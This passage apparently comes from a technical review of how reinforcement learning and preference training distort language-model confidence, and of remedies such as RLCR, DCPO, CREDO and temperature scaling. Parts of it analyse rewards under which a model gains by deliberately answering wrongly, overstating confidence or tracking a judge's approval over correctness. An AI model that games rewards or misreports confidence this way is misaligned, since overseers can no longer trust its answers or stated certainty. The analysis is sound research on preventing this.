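PPO-C's formula could carry over because it needs only a score for the answer without its confidence, and a checker provides one. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let m be the running average of z. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

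p + 2(p − m)(c − 0.5)

This is linear in c, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. A model with an average accuracy of 70% would maximize its reward by stating 0% on an answer with a 60% chance of being right. PPO-C with a checker could therefore teach a model to sort its answers into better and worse ones, which would raise AUROC, but the stated confidences would not be usable as percentages.

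The formula's second weakness is that it reduces to m when the model states zero confidence, however good the answer is, so the model gains nothing by improving that answer. This is true whether a reward model or a checker scores the answer.

The calibrated DPO loss transfers more easily to outcome rewards. A checker can supply the preference pairs, as in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, and the loss would then favour high confidence on correct solutions and low confidence on incorrect ones.

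### A correctness reward with a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence c. The reward is

z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (c − p)²

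which is highest when c equals p. Take p = 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20 |

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This is the core of Damani and colleagues' proof that accuracy and calibration are compatible. The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an honestly reported confidence of p = 0.6 earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

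The table compares RLCR with GRPO on a correctness reward alone, using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness → RLCR | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63% → 62% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| | Six other datasets | 54% → 56% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 73% → 73% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| | Five other datasets | 53% → 51% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

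Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, RLCR made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also made calibration on unfamiliar tasks better than before any training, but the ECE was still above 0.2, which is high. On these tasks, the model's confidence in several incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

The new reward mattered more than the request to analyse uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, while the model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.34 with the analysis. However, the penalty can act only on confidence values that the model samples, so a narrow confidence prior slows its effect.

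RLCR still rewards guessing. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence. The best policy is therefore to guess and state the confidence accurately rather than abstain. A developer can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

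Small changes to RLCR can make deliberate errors profitable. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The model never gains by misreporting its confidence or by choosing a less likely answer if

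f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

The equality makes honest confidence optimal. The inequality after it means higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The last condition requires a right answer to receive at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. A plain correctness reward meets all the conditions, but only because it does not depend on confidence. If the expression in the inequality is below zero, as in RLCR, where it equals −2, honest confidence is the only optimal report.

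RLCR only just meets the last condition, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling the Brier penalty violates this condition, because an honest answer then earns p(2p − 1) on average. That is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier penalty, the wrong answer does better whenever p is below about 65%.

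The conditions also connect RLCR to Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1 − t) points for wrong answers, where t is a confidence threshold. Suppose t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which favors low values, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence c exceeds t. The expected score then equals RLCR's reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA in which the harder questions lacked paragraphs needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy after training.

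| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, the relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence instead of attempting an answer. Exploitable rewards did not always cause harm. The double penalty barely changed accuracy on the ordinary version of HotpotQA or on one of two mathematics datasets, but it reduced accuracy to almost zero on the other mathematics dataset.

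Meeting the conditions did not guarantee good training either. Training with one reward that satisfied all of them, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), cut accuracy on the easy problems of that second mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%. The conditions describe the best policy for a reward, and training may not reach that policy.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Damani and colleagues proved that accuracy and calibration are compatible aims, but Ma and colleagues argue that they conflict. Their argument concerns the direction of a single training step. They define a model's confidence on a question as the average confidence of its possible responses, and assume that right responses have higher confidence than wrong ones. If the model is overconfident on average, one way to lower its confidence is to shift probability away from high-confidence responses. These are more often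 right, so the shift also lowers accuracy.

The results need not contradict each other, because two goals can share an optimum and still conflict before the model reaches it. Damani and colleagues assume that the model can choose the best answer and confidence for every question. Ma and colleagues assume that calibration improves by moving probability between whole responses, and they hold the model's accuracy, which is the calibration target, fixed during that move.

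Much depends on that last assumption, because if accuracy can change, improving it reduces overconfidence. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% without changing these confidences, the average rises to 91%, but the gap shrinks to 31 points.

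RLCR's penalty also differs from the one in the argument because it compares each stated confidence with whether that answer is correct. If an overconfident model always states 95%, a right answer incurs a penalty of 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025, so the penalty increases the incentive to answer correctly.

A more practical reason RLCR could lower accuracy is that each response gets a single reward, which affects both its reasoning and its confidence. In a group of eight responses, six might be right at 90% confidence, one right at 30% and one wrong at 90%. Their rewards would be 0.99, 0.51 and −0.81 respectively, with an average of 0.705 across the group. The right answer at 30% falls below the average, so training discourages its correct reasoning along with its poor confidence.

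Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), Ma and colleagues' remedy, avoids this by rewarding the two parts separately. Only correctness affects the reasoning and answer tokens. The confidence tokens instead receive

−|c − (λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × z)|

where group accuracy is the share of right answers among the responses to the same question. It is a steadier target than the correctness of a single response, while z lets the model learn to distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B.

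| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are good evidence for separating the rewards. The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is more mixed. Ma and colleagues compare DCPO with a GRPO accuracy of 60.4%, but the GRPO model scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, less than a point above RLCR. The drop is clearer on programming. On one set of problems, accuracy was 32.0% with GRPO, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO, while RLCR and DCPO had nearly the same ECE.

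Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is one half and the model gets a question right 60% of the time but cannot tell which attempts are right. The target is 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Because the reward uses absolute error, the model does best by reporting the median target, 80%, rather than its true accuracy of 60%. DCPO's results are therefore better than its formula would suggest, and a natural next test would be to combine its separate rewards with a Brier penalty.

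### Changing the probability of the answer token

RLCR and DCPO target stated confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues instead targeted the answer token, which the model copies from its reasoning with near certainty. They removed the GRPO reward from that token and gave it a separate loss, which trains the model to put 100% probability on the chosen option when the answer is right and equal probability on every option when it is wrong.

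Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, GRPO and the new method both averaged 86% accuracy, but the new method reduced average ECE from 0.13 to 0.09. Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone had an ECE of 0.06 but an accuracy of 83%. The new method also reduced ECE on datasets outside the training data.

The chosen targets limit how good the calibration can become. With K options and a probability p of being right, the loss is lowest when the chosen option has a probability of

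p + (1 − p)/K

This is always above p unless the answer is certain to be right. For a choice between "Safe" and "Unsafe" with p = 0.88, the best value is 0.94, which is 6 percentage points too high. In tests on OpenAI's moderation data, where accuracy was 88% to 90%, the remaining ECE was 0.07 to 0.09, so the targets could account for much of it. Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to keep the probability above 1/K so that the final choice would still agree with the reasoning.

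The method needs a correctness label and a fixed list of options. Where both exist, it should also work on a preference-trained model, because an answer token can copy the reasoning regardless of which reward the model was trained on. It doesn't apply directly to essays or conversations, where no single token contains the answer.

### How GRPO can distort a proper score

A proper scoring rule encourages calibration only if the training algorithm preserves that incentive. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that the original GRPO can make a model overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

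Suppose a model predicts an event that happens 70% of the time. Half of the responses in a group give a probability of 70% and half give 90%, and all are scored against the same outcome. The table lists their Brier rewards.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Lead of 90% | Lead after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +2 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.32 | −2 |
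| Average | | | −0.04 | +0.8 |

Without the division, the rare but large penalty outweighs the frequent small gains, so training favors the honest 70% prediction. The division makes the penalty and the gains the same size, so only their frequency matters and training favors the more extreme prediction.

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect with a logarithmic score, which is also proper. They trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with the original GRPO, 0.04 without the division and 0.04 with PPO, while accuracy was 67% to 68% in all three cases. AUROC was lower with the division, at 0.69 against 0.72. In a simpler simulation, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest or highest available value, and clipping had no noticeable effect. They calculated that the Brier score produces the same bias in the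 training signal, but did not train a model with that score.

A result from October 2026 shows that the distortion need not produce overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with any number of outcomes. If outcome k has true probability q(k), and s(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards when k occurs, training with a large group moves the model towards probabilities proportional to

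q(k) / s(k)

In the example above, the standard deviations are 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. Dividing the probabilities by these gives 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 ≈ 1.9, so the target is about 90%. If the model instead starts out too low, with half of its responses at 20% and half at 40%, the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.06. Both values then equal 5 and the target is 50%, so training would flatten the prediction instead of exaggerating it. With more than two outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation can also move probability from one outcome to another.

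In Ye and colleagues' training runs, the distortion appeared as overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search the news and forecast events, once with a Brier reward and once with a logarithmic one. Under both rewards, the division made the probabilities worse but left the accuracy of the top prediction about the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

These analyses assume that all responses in a group share the same outcome. In RLCR, some responses to a question can be right and others wrong, so the calculation does not apply directly. It should become more relevant as training makes the model more likely to repeat the same answer, because responses that all give the same answer are all right or all wrong. Tan and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving out the division.

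Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation is the only remedy here that needs no correctness label of its own and applies equally to preference feedback and outcome rewards. It is irrelevant to PPO and DPO, which do not perform this division.

### What can replace the correctness label

RLCR, DCPO and Yaldiz and colleagues' method all need a correctness label z, which is unavailable for many prompts in preference training, such as a request for a wedding speech. The easiest substitute is the judge's verdict, with z = 1 if the judge approves of the answer. But under a Brier penalty, the model would then learn to state the chance that the judge approves of its answer rather than the chance that it is correct. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators accepted 65% of a trained model's wrong answers. With those verdicts as z, the model would minimize its penalty on those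 wrong answers by stating about 65% confidence.

A real correctness label would not be enough if the judge also saw the stated confidence. Suppose the judge adds a bonus of b × c to the reward. The part of the total reward that depends on confidence is then b × c − (c − p)², which is highest at

c = p + b/2

up to a limit of 100%. With a bonus of 0.2, the best report is 10 points too high. A developer who adds a calibration reward to preference training should therefore borrow a step from PPO-C and remove the confidence before the judge scores the answer.

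For factual writing, a fact-checker can supply the missing label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. A language model with access to evidence rated how factual each sentence was on the same scale. If v is this rating and c the stated confidence, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the GRPO version rewards each sentence in proportion to

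1 + [v ln c + (1 − v) ln(1 − c)] / M

where M is a constant that sets the scale. The reward is highest when c equals v.

The DPO version uses pairs of answers with identical sentences. The preferred answer has the fact-checker's ratings as its confidence scores, and the rejected answer has different, random scores. Because only the scores differ, the model learns about confidence rather than style. This method does not distinguish small errors from large ones, because a score off by one point is rejected just like a score off by nine.

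Zhang and colleagues report that their method gives better calibration than methods that compare many samples and is about 20 times faster. The trained models also did well on short questions. Both starting models were released chat models that had already had preference training, so preference training does not rule out later learning to state confidence more accurately.

The experiment shows that DPO, an algorithm designed for preferences, can train confidence when a fact-checker chooses the preferred answer. It doesn't show that ordinary human preferences could do the same. The GRPO version also does not meet Tan and colleagues' last condition, because a plainly false sentence with zero confidence earns as much as a true one with full confidence. Zhang and colleagues do not penalise a sentence merely for being false, and they add rewards for informativeness and format to protect the quality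 of the text. The DPO pairs avoid the problem of rewarding false sentences because neither answer can win by containing worse sentences.

Using a fact-checker extends these remedies to biographies, medical explanations and other writing made up of factual claims. But a fact-checker cannot be used to determine how confident a model should be that a speech is moving or that advice suits the person who asked for it.

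## Remedies that repair confidence between or after training stages

Changing the reward requires a new run of reinforcement learning. Other repairs adjust the model's confidence directly, whatever distorted it, so the same repair might work after training on either preference feedback or outcome rewards. Researchers have tried only some combinations of repair and training method.

| Repair | What it needs | Confidence it repairs | Tests so far |
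|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Questions with known answers, or the pretrained model | Token probabilities | After preference training |
| Fine-tuning on correct multiple-choice answers | Questions with known answers | Token probabilities | After preference training |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | A checker | Token probabilities, including that of "Yes" when asked if an answer is right | On a released model, after reinforcement learning |
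| Fine-tuning hedges to match sample agreement | Questions only | Hedging | On released models from families that use both kinds |
| Widening the range of stated confidence | A checker | Stated confidence | Before a calibration reward, once with outcome-reward training first |
| A separate confidence readout | A checker | A new score outside the text | During outcome-reward training |

### One temperature for every answer

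Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues tried on a preference-trained model, leaves the weights alone. For options with raw scores z, a temperature T gives the probabilities

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest calibration error on questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 98% and "No" 2%, which is odds of 49 to 1. With T = 2.5, the odds become 49^(1/2.5), or about 4.7, and the probability of "Yes" falls to 83%. The same rule applies to every answer:

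| Confidence before | Confidence with T = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 86% |
| 98% | 83% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 60% | 54% |

Temperature scaling that lowers 98% confidence to 83% is a good correction if those answers are right 83% of the time. But it gives 83% to every answer that started at 98%, whether right or wrong. With two options, the higher of two confidences stays higher, so AUROC cannot change. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes the same point about models that grade steps of reasoning. It also describes isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve instead of a single number. This can correct more shapes of error but cannot fix a reversed ranking.

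When questions have three or more options, temperature scaling can change which answers the model is most confident in. Suppose one question has two options at 60% and 40%, and another has one option at 62% and three at 12.7% each. The model starts out more confident in its top answer to the second question, but with T = 2 the top probabilities become 55% and 42%, which reverses the order. This reordering may help or hurt AUROC, because T is a single setting for the whole model.

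A single temperature also cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. After training with RLCR, which combines a correctness reward with a Brier penalty, Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B model was underconfident on MATH-500 but 23 points overconfident on MinervaMath. Applying the formula to the model's stated percentages with T above 1 would reduce its overconfidence on MinervaMath but worsen its underconfidence on MATH-500.

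The best temperature for one set of questions may not work as well on new kinds. Xiao, Hou and colleagues fitted temperatures to their three DPO models, which roughly halved ECE on familiar kinds of question. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the data used for fitting, the same temperatures reduced ECE by 44% for the Tülu model, 25% for Mistral and only 12% for OLMo 2.

When no labeled answers are available, the pretrained model can serve as the reference, since it is often better calibrated than the trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature T so that the trained model's confidence matches the pretrained model's. They use only questions on which both models give the same answer. When the models disagree, the pretrained model's confidence underestimates how often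 the trained model is right, so including those questions would make T too large.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and takes the confidence from the pretrained model. It runs the trained model's answer through the pretrained model and uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. A version that needs less compute learns to map the trained model's internal state to that of the pretrained model. Across five datasets and three model families, BaseCal's ECE was on average 43% lower than that of the best other methods that use no labels. Both methods depend on the pretrained model being well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this holds for direct answers but not for mathematics problems answered with reasoning.

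Reasoning also makes temperature scaling harder to apply. If the answer token merely copies the conclusion of the reasoning, its probability is of little use for judging correctness, even after rescaling. Raising the temperature of every token would make the sampled answers more varied, but it would also change the reasoning and could introduce mistakes.

### Fine-tuning a preference-trained model on correct answers

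Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can change which answers receive high confidence. The calibration-aware fine-tuning of Xiao and colleagues starts from a preference-trained model and uses 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The basic version trains the model to predict the correct letter with the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, which favours probabilities that match how often answers are correct.

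A second version adds an explicit calibration penalty and also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy further. The penalty groups questions into bins by confidence and pulls the model's confidence in each bin towards the accuracy measured there. Used alone, the penalty drove the model to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

The two versions correspond to "calibratable" and "non-calibratable" models. Suppose the most accurate perfectly calibrated model gets 60% of the questions right. A model with 55% accuracy is calibratable, because it could reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy is non-calibratable, because no perfectly calibrated model is that accurate.

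For ordinary ECE, this threshold cannot be a hard limit. On four-option questions, the model with 70% accuracy could always give its chosen letter a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, which would bring its ECE to zero without changing its answers. The distinction better describes what happened in fine-tuning, where pushing accuracy higher left more calibration error. The table averages the three DPO models.

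| | Accuracy, familiar datasets | ECE, familiar datasets | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 63% | 0.18 | 73% | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | 63% | 0.09 | 73% | 0.09 |
| Basic fine-tuning | 65% | 0.05 | 76% | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning with calibration penalty | 84% | 0.10 | 76% | 0.08 |

A 21-point rise in accuracy from 3,000 questions is surprising, especially as accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only 3 points, so the 84% figure may be unreliable. Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling also depends on the measure. On a version of ECE that uses the probabilities of all four options, temperature scaling had lower error than basic fine-tuning on the familiar datasets (0.04 against 0.07) but higher error on ARC-Challenge (0.09 against 0.05).

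The repair largely preserved the gains from preference training. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to everyday requests over the DPO models' answers between 47% and 62% of the time. But the experiment measured calibration only on the probability of a single answer letter, given without reasoning, so it doesn't show that the models became better calibrated in ordinary conversation.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

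Xie and colleagues propose a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after reinforcement learning. The same form of SFT gave the lowest calibration error in their comparison with GRPO and DPO. For mathematics and factual questions, they sampled answers from the model and trained it on correct ones. They also showed the model right and wrong answers, asked whether each was correct, and trained it on the true "Yes" or "No".

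Fine-tuning a model on its own answers protects its abilities. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy on that benchmark fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions instead raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

This fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.89 on the four of the seven test tasks that measure confidence as a choice between two options. Temperature scaling cannot change AUROC on those tasks.

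Xie and colleagues also measured the gain in accuracy in their retrieval test on TriviaQA. In this test, the model looks up documents when its confidence is below a threshold and then answers again, and the system keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence.

| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 1% | 22% | 7.9 points |
| | 90% | 31% | 10.6 points |
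| | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 points |
| After SFT | 20% | 19% | 8.3 points |
| | 70% | 58% | 18.8 points |
| | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 points |

The main benefit of SFT was control over the retrieval rate. After SFT, the system obtained 95% of the possible gain with 58% of the retrievals, a retrieval rate that the original model did not come near at any of these thresholds. The benefit is less clear at low retrieval rates, because SFT had lowered the model's accuracy without documents from 54.2% to 52.5%. The gain in the fourth row is slightly larger than in the first, but the model's accuracy is still about a point below the original model's.

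Unlike both of these methods, the one Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* requires only questions, without known answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how well each answer agreed with the others. A second model then rewrote the answers with matching hedges, such as "unlikely" for 20–30% agreement, "possible" for 40–55% and "certain" above 90%. They fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

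They started from instruction-tuned versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two families whose full training includes both preference tuning and outcome rewards. On the score that *MetaFaith* also uses, where 1 is a perfect match, Tülu 3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.71 and OLMo 2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.59 and 0.58. OLMo 2 13B's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the dataset.

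The method fine-tunes a model to match its wording to its sampling confidence, which is how often it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. This can undo the effect of a judge that penalized hedging, but it doesn't correct overconfidence in the distribution of answers. If sharpening has taught a model to give the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, fine-tuning teaches it to call that answer "very likely".

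### Widening the range before a calibration reward

A reward for calibrated confidence works slowly if the model rarely states low values. CalibSFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, therefore uses supervised fine-tuning to supply those values before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then receives a new stated confidence:

target = 0.5 × success rate on the question + 0.5 × z

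where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, right answers receive 65% and wrong ones 15%. The average target is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%, so a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating the true 30%.

With equal weights, right answers get targets of at least 50% and wrong answers get targets of at most 50%. With a larger weight on the success rate, a wrong answer can get a higher target than a right one. At a weight of 0.75, for example, a right answer to a question with a 10% success rate gets a target of 33%, while a wrong answer to a question with a 90% success rate gets 68%. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, that change lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76.

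Of the raw confidence targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. To balance the targets, Wang and colleagues drew 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values, 34,900 in all. The model learns the confidence from every example, but learns the reasoning and answer only from correct ones, so that it is not trained to repeat its own mistakes.

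Balancing widens the range of confidence, but it also makes low confidence far more common in the training data than the model's accuracy warrants. After CalibSFT alone, ECE on the easy GSM8K problems rose from 0.03 to 0.31, although accuracy stayed near 95%. Outside mathematics, average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. CalibSFT is therefore better suited to preparing a model for further training than to repairing a finished one.

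Wang and colleagues combined CalibSFT with five methods that reward accurate stated confidence. Four of them, RLCR, DCPO, CoCA and C3RL, train answers and confidence together. The fifth, ReDoubt, trains first with a correctness reward alone and then trains only the confidence, and they applied CalibSFT between these two stages. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without and with CalibSFT, averaged over eight mathematics datasets and eight others.

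| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

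Every average improved, and accuracy rose by about one point. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and dataset. One exception was DCPO on the reading test DROP, where ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.14 while AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.76. Without CalibSFT, the model had mostly stated a confidence close to its average accuracy, which kept its ECE low.

The ReDoubt result shows that CalibSFT can help after a stage of outcome rewards. The method doesn't depend on what narrowed the model's range, so it should also help when a reward model narrowed it, provided the developer has questions with checkable answers. This still needs to be tested on checkpoints from before and after preference training.

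### Reading confidence outside the text

CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, does away with the sampled number. After its answer and a short analysis of what might be wrong, the model reaches a position reserved for two special tokens, H for high and L for low. The confidence is their relative probability:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

The model can express a confidence of 37% even if it has never written "37%". During GRPO training, a separate loss, (c − t)², moves the model's confidence c towards a target t, the average of the answer's correctness and the group's accuracy. Because c is a smooth function of the model's weights, ordinary gradient descent can adjust it directly.

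The squared error avoids the bias that absolute error causes in DCPO. In the earlier example, the best report changes from 80% under DCPO to the average target, 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

Besides repairing the readout, CREDO rewards useful analysis and gives more weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes when training the answers. Without that weighting, accuracy fell from 75% to 72% in mathematics and from 61% to 57% in programming. Fan and colleagues therefore ran comparisons that separate the effects of these parts. The table shows results from one training run of each method on mathematics with Qwen3-8B.

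| Training and readout | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated number | 72% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| GRPO, average over the probabilities of the digits | 72% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| RLCR, stated number | 68% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| DCPO, stated number | 72% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| H and L tokens, trained only through the reward | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GRPO with a separate predictor of correctness | 70% | 0.11 | 0.90 |
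| CREDO | 75% | 0.09 | 0.93 |

The second and sixth rows matter most for repair. Averaging over the digits the model might have written, instead of sampling one, raised AUROC without extra training. A predictor with no influence on the answers came close to CREDO's calibration. A model trained on correctness alone therefore retained much more information about its errors than its stated confidence reflected. The fifth row shows that reserving two tokens is not enough, since most of the improvement comes from the direct loss.

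CREDO's advantage carried over when Fan and colleagues trained on programming and tested on mathematics. Its average ECE was 0.12, against 0.17 for RLCR and 0.34 for GRPO. In practice, CREDO's finer scale also gives more confidence thresholds to choose from, with 372 on mathematics against 22 for DCPO. Among the most confident half of each method's answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.8% of DCPO's.

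A readout of this kind could avoid two earlier problems. Every response adjusts c, so training does not have to wait until the model happens to state a low value. The correction still weakens near the extremes, because the gradient on the difference between the two tokens' raw scores is

2(c − t) × c(1 − c)

For an average target of 30%, this is 0.062 when c is 95% but only 0.0014 when c is 99.9%, so a model that starts out almost certain would still learn slowly.

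The readout could also avoid a reward model's bias toward confident wording, because the confidence score would not be in the text being graded if the developer removed the H or L token first. Preference training could still shift the readout through the shared weights, and the loss would still need a correctness label. Fan and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming with a checker. They suggest graded reward models as a next step, but a readout trained on a judge's grades would learn to predict the judge's approval rather than correctness.

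### Whether a repair lasts

A temperature is correct only for the model it was fitted to. In the opening example, T = 2.5 lowered 98% confidence to 83%. If another stage of training squares the odds, from 49 to 2,401, the same temperature gives 96%. The developer would need T = 5 to get back to 83%.

Even ordinary fine-tuning can undo calibration. *Continual Calibration* (2026) examines sets of possible answers built to contain the right one 90% of the time. After Pythia-1.4B trained on one new task, the sets contained the right answer only 67% of the time on average, though accuracy stayed within five points of its starting level. For Llama 3 8B, recalibrating with 1,000 fresh examples per task kept the drop in this rate to about one point.

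In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), fine-tuning on new tasks also generally worsened the Brier score of stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Standard SFT worsened it by 14.7 points in one case. The paper's gentler training method reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Neither paper tests later preference training or outcome rewards, and a literature search found no study that repairs a model's confidence and then applies either in its ordinary form. Xie and colleagues started GRPO and DPO from the original model, not the one they had repaired with SFT. The closest test is CalibSFT, whose wider range of confidence values persisted through reinforcement learning. After RLCR, the effective number of different confidence values on tasks outside mathematics was 73 with CalibSFT and 7 without it. But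 RLCR rewards accurate confidence, which favors preserving the repair.

A plain correctness reward does not directly push stated confidence in a consistent direction, so it should do less damage to a repair than a biased reward model would. By the earlier formula, a reward model's bonus b for high confidence pushes a model that already states high confidence 98% of the time by only 0.02b. If a repair has lowered that share to 50%, the push is 0.25b, about 13 times as much. More varied stated confidence strengthens the effect of a biased reward model as well as that of a calibration reward, so a repair made before preference training may need repeating afterwards.
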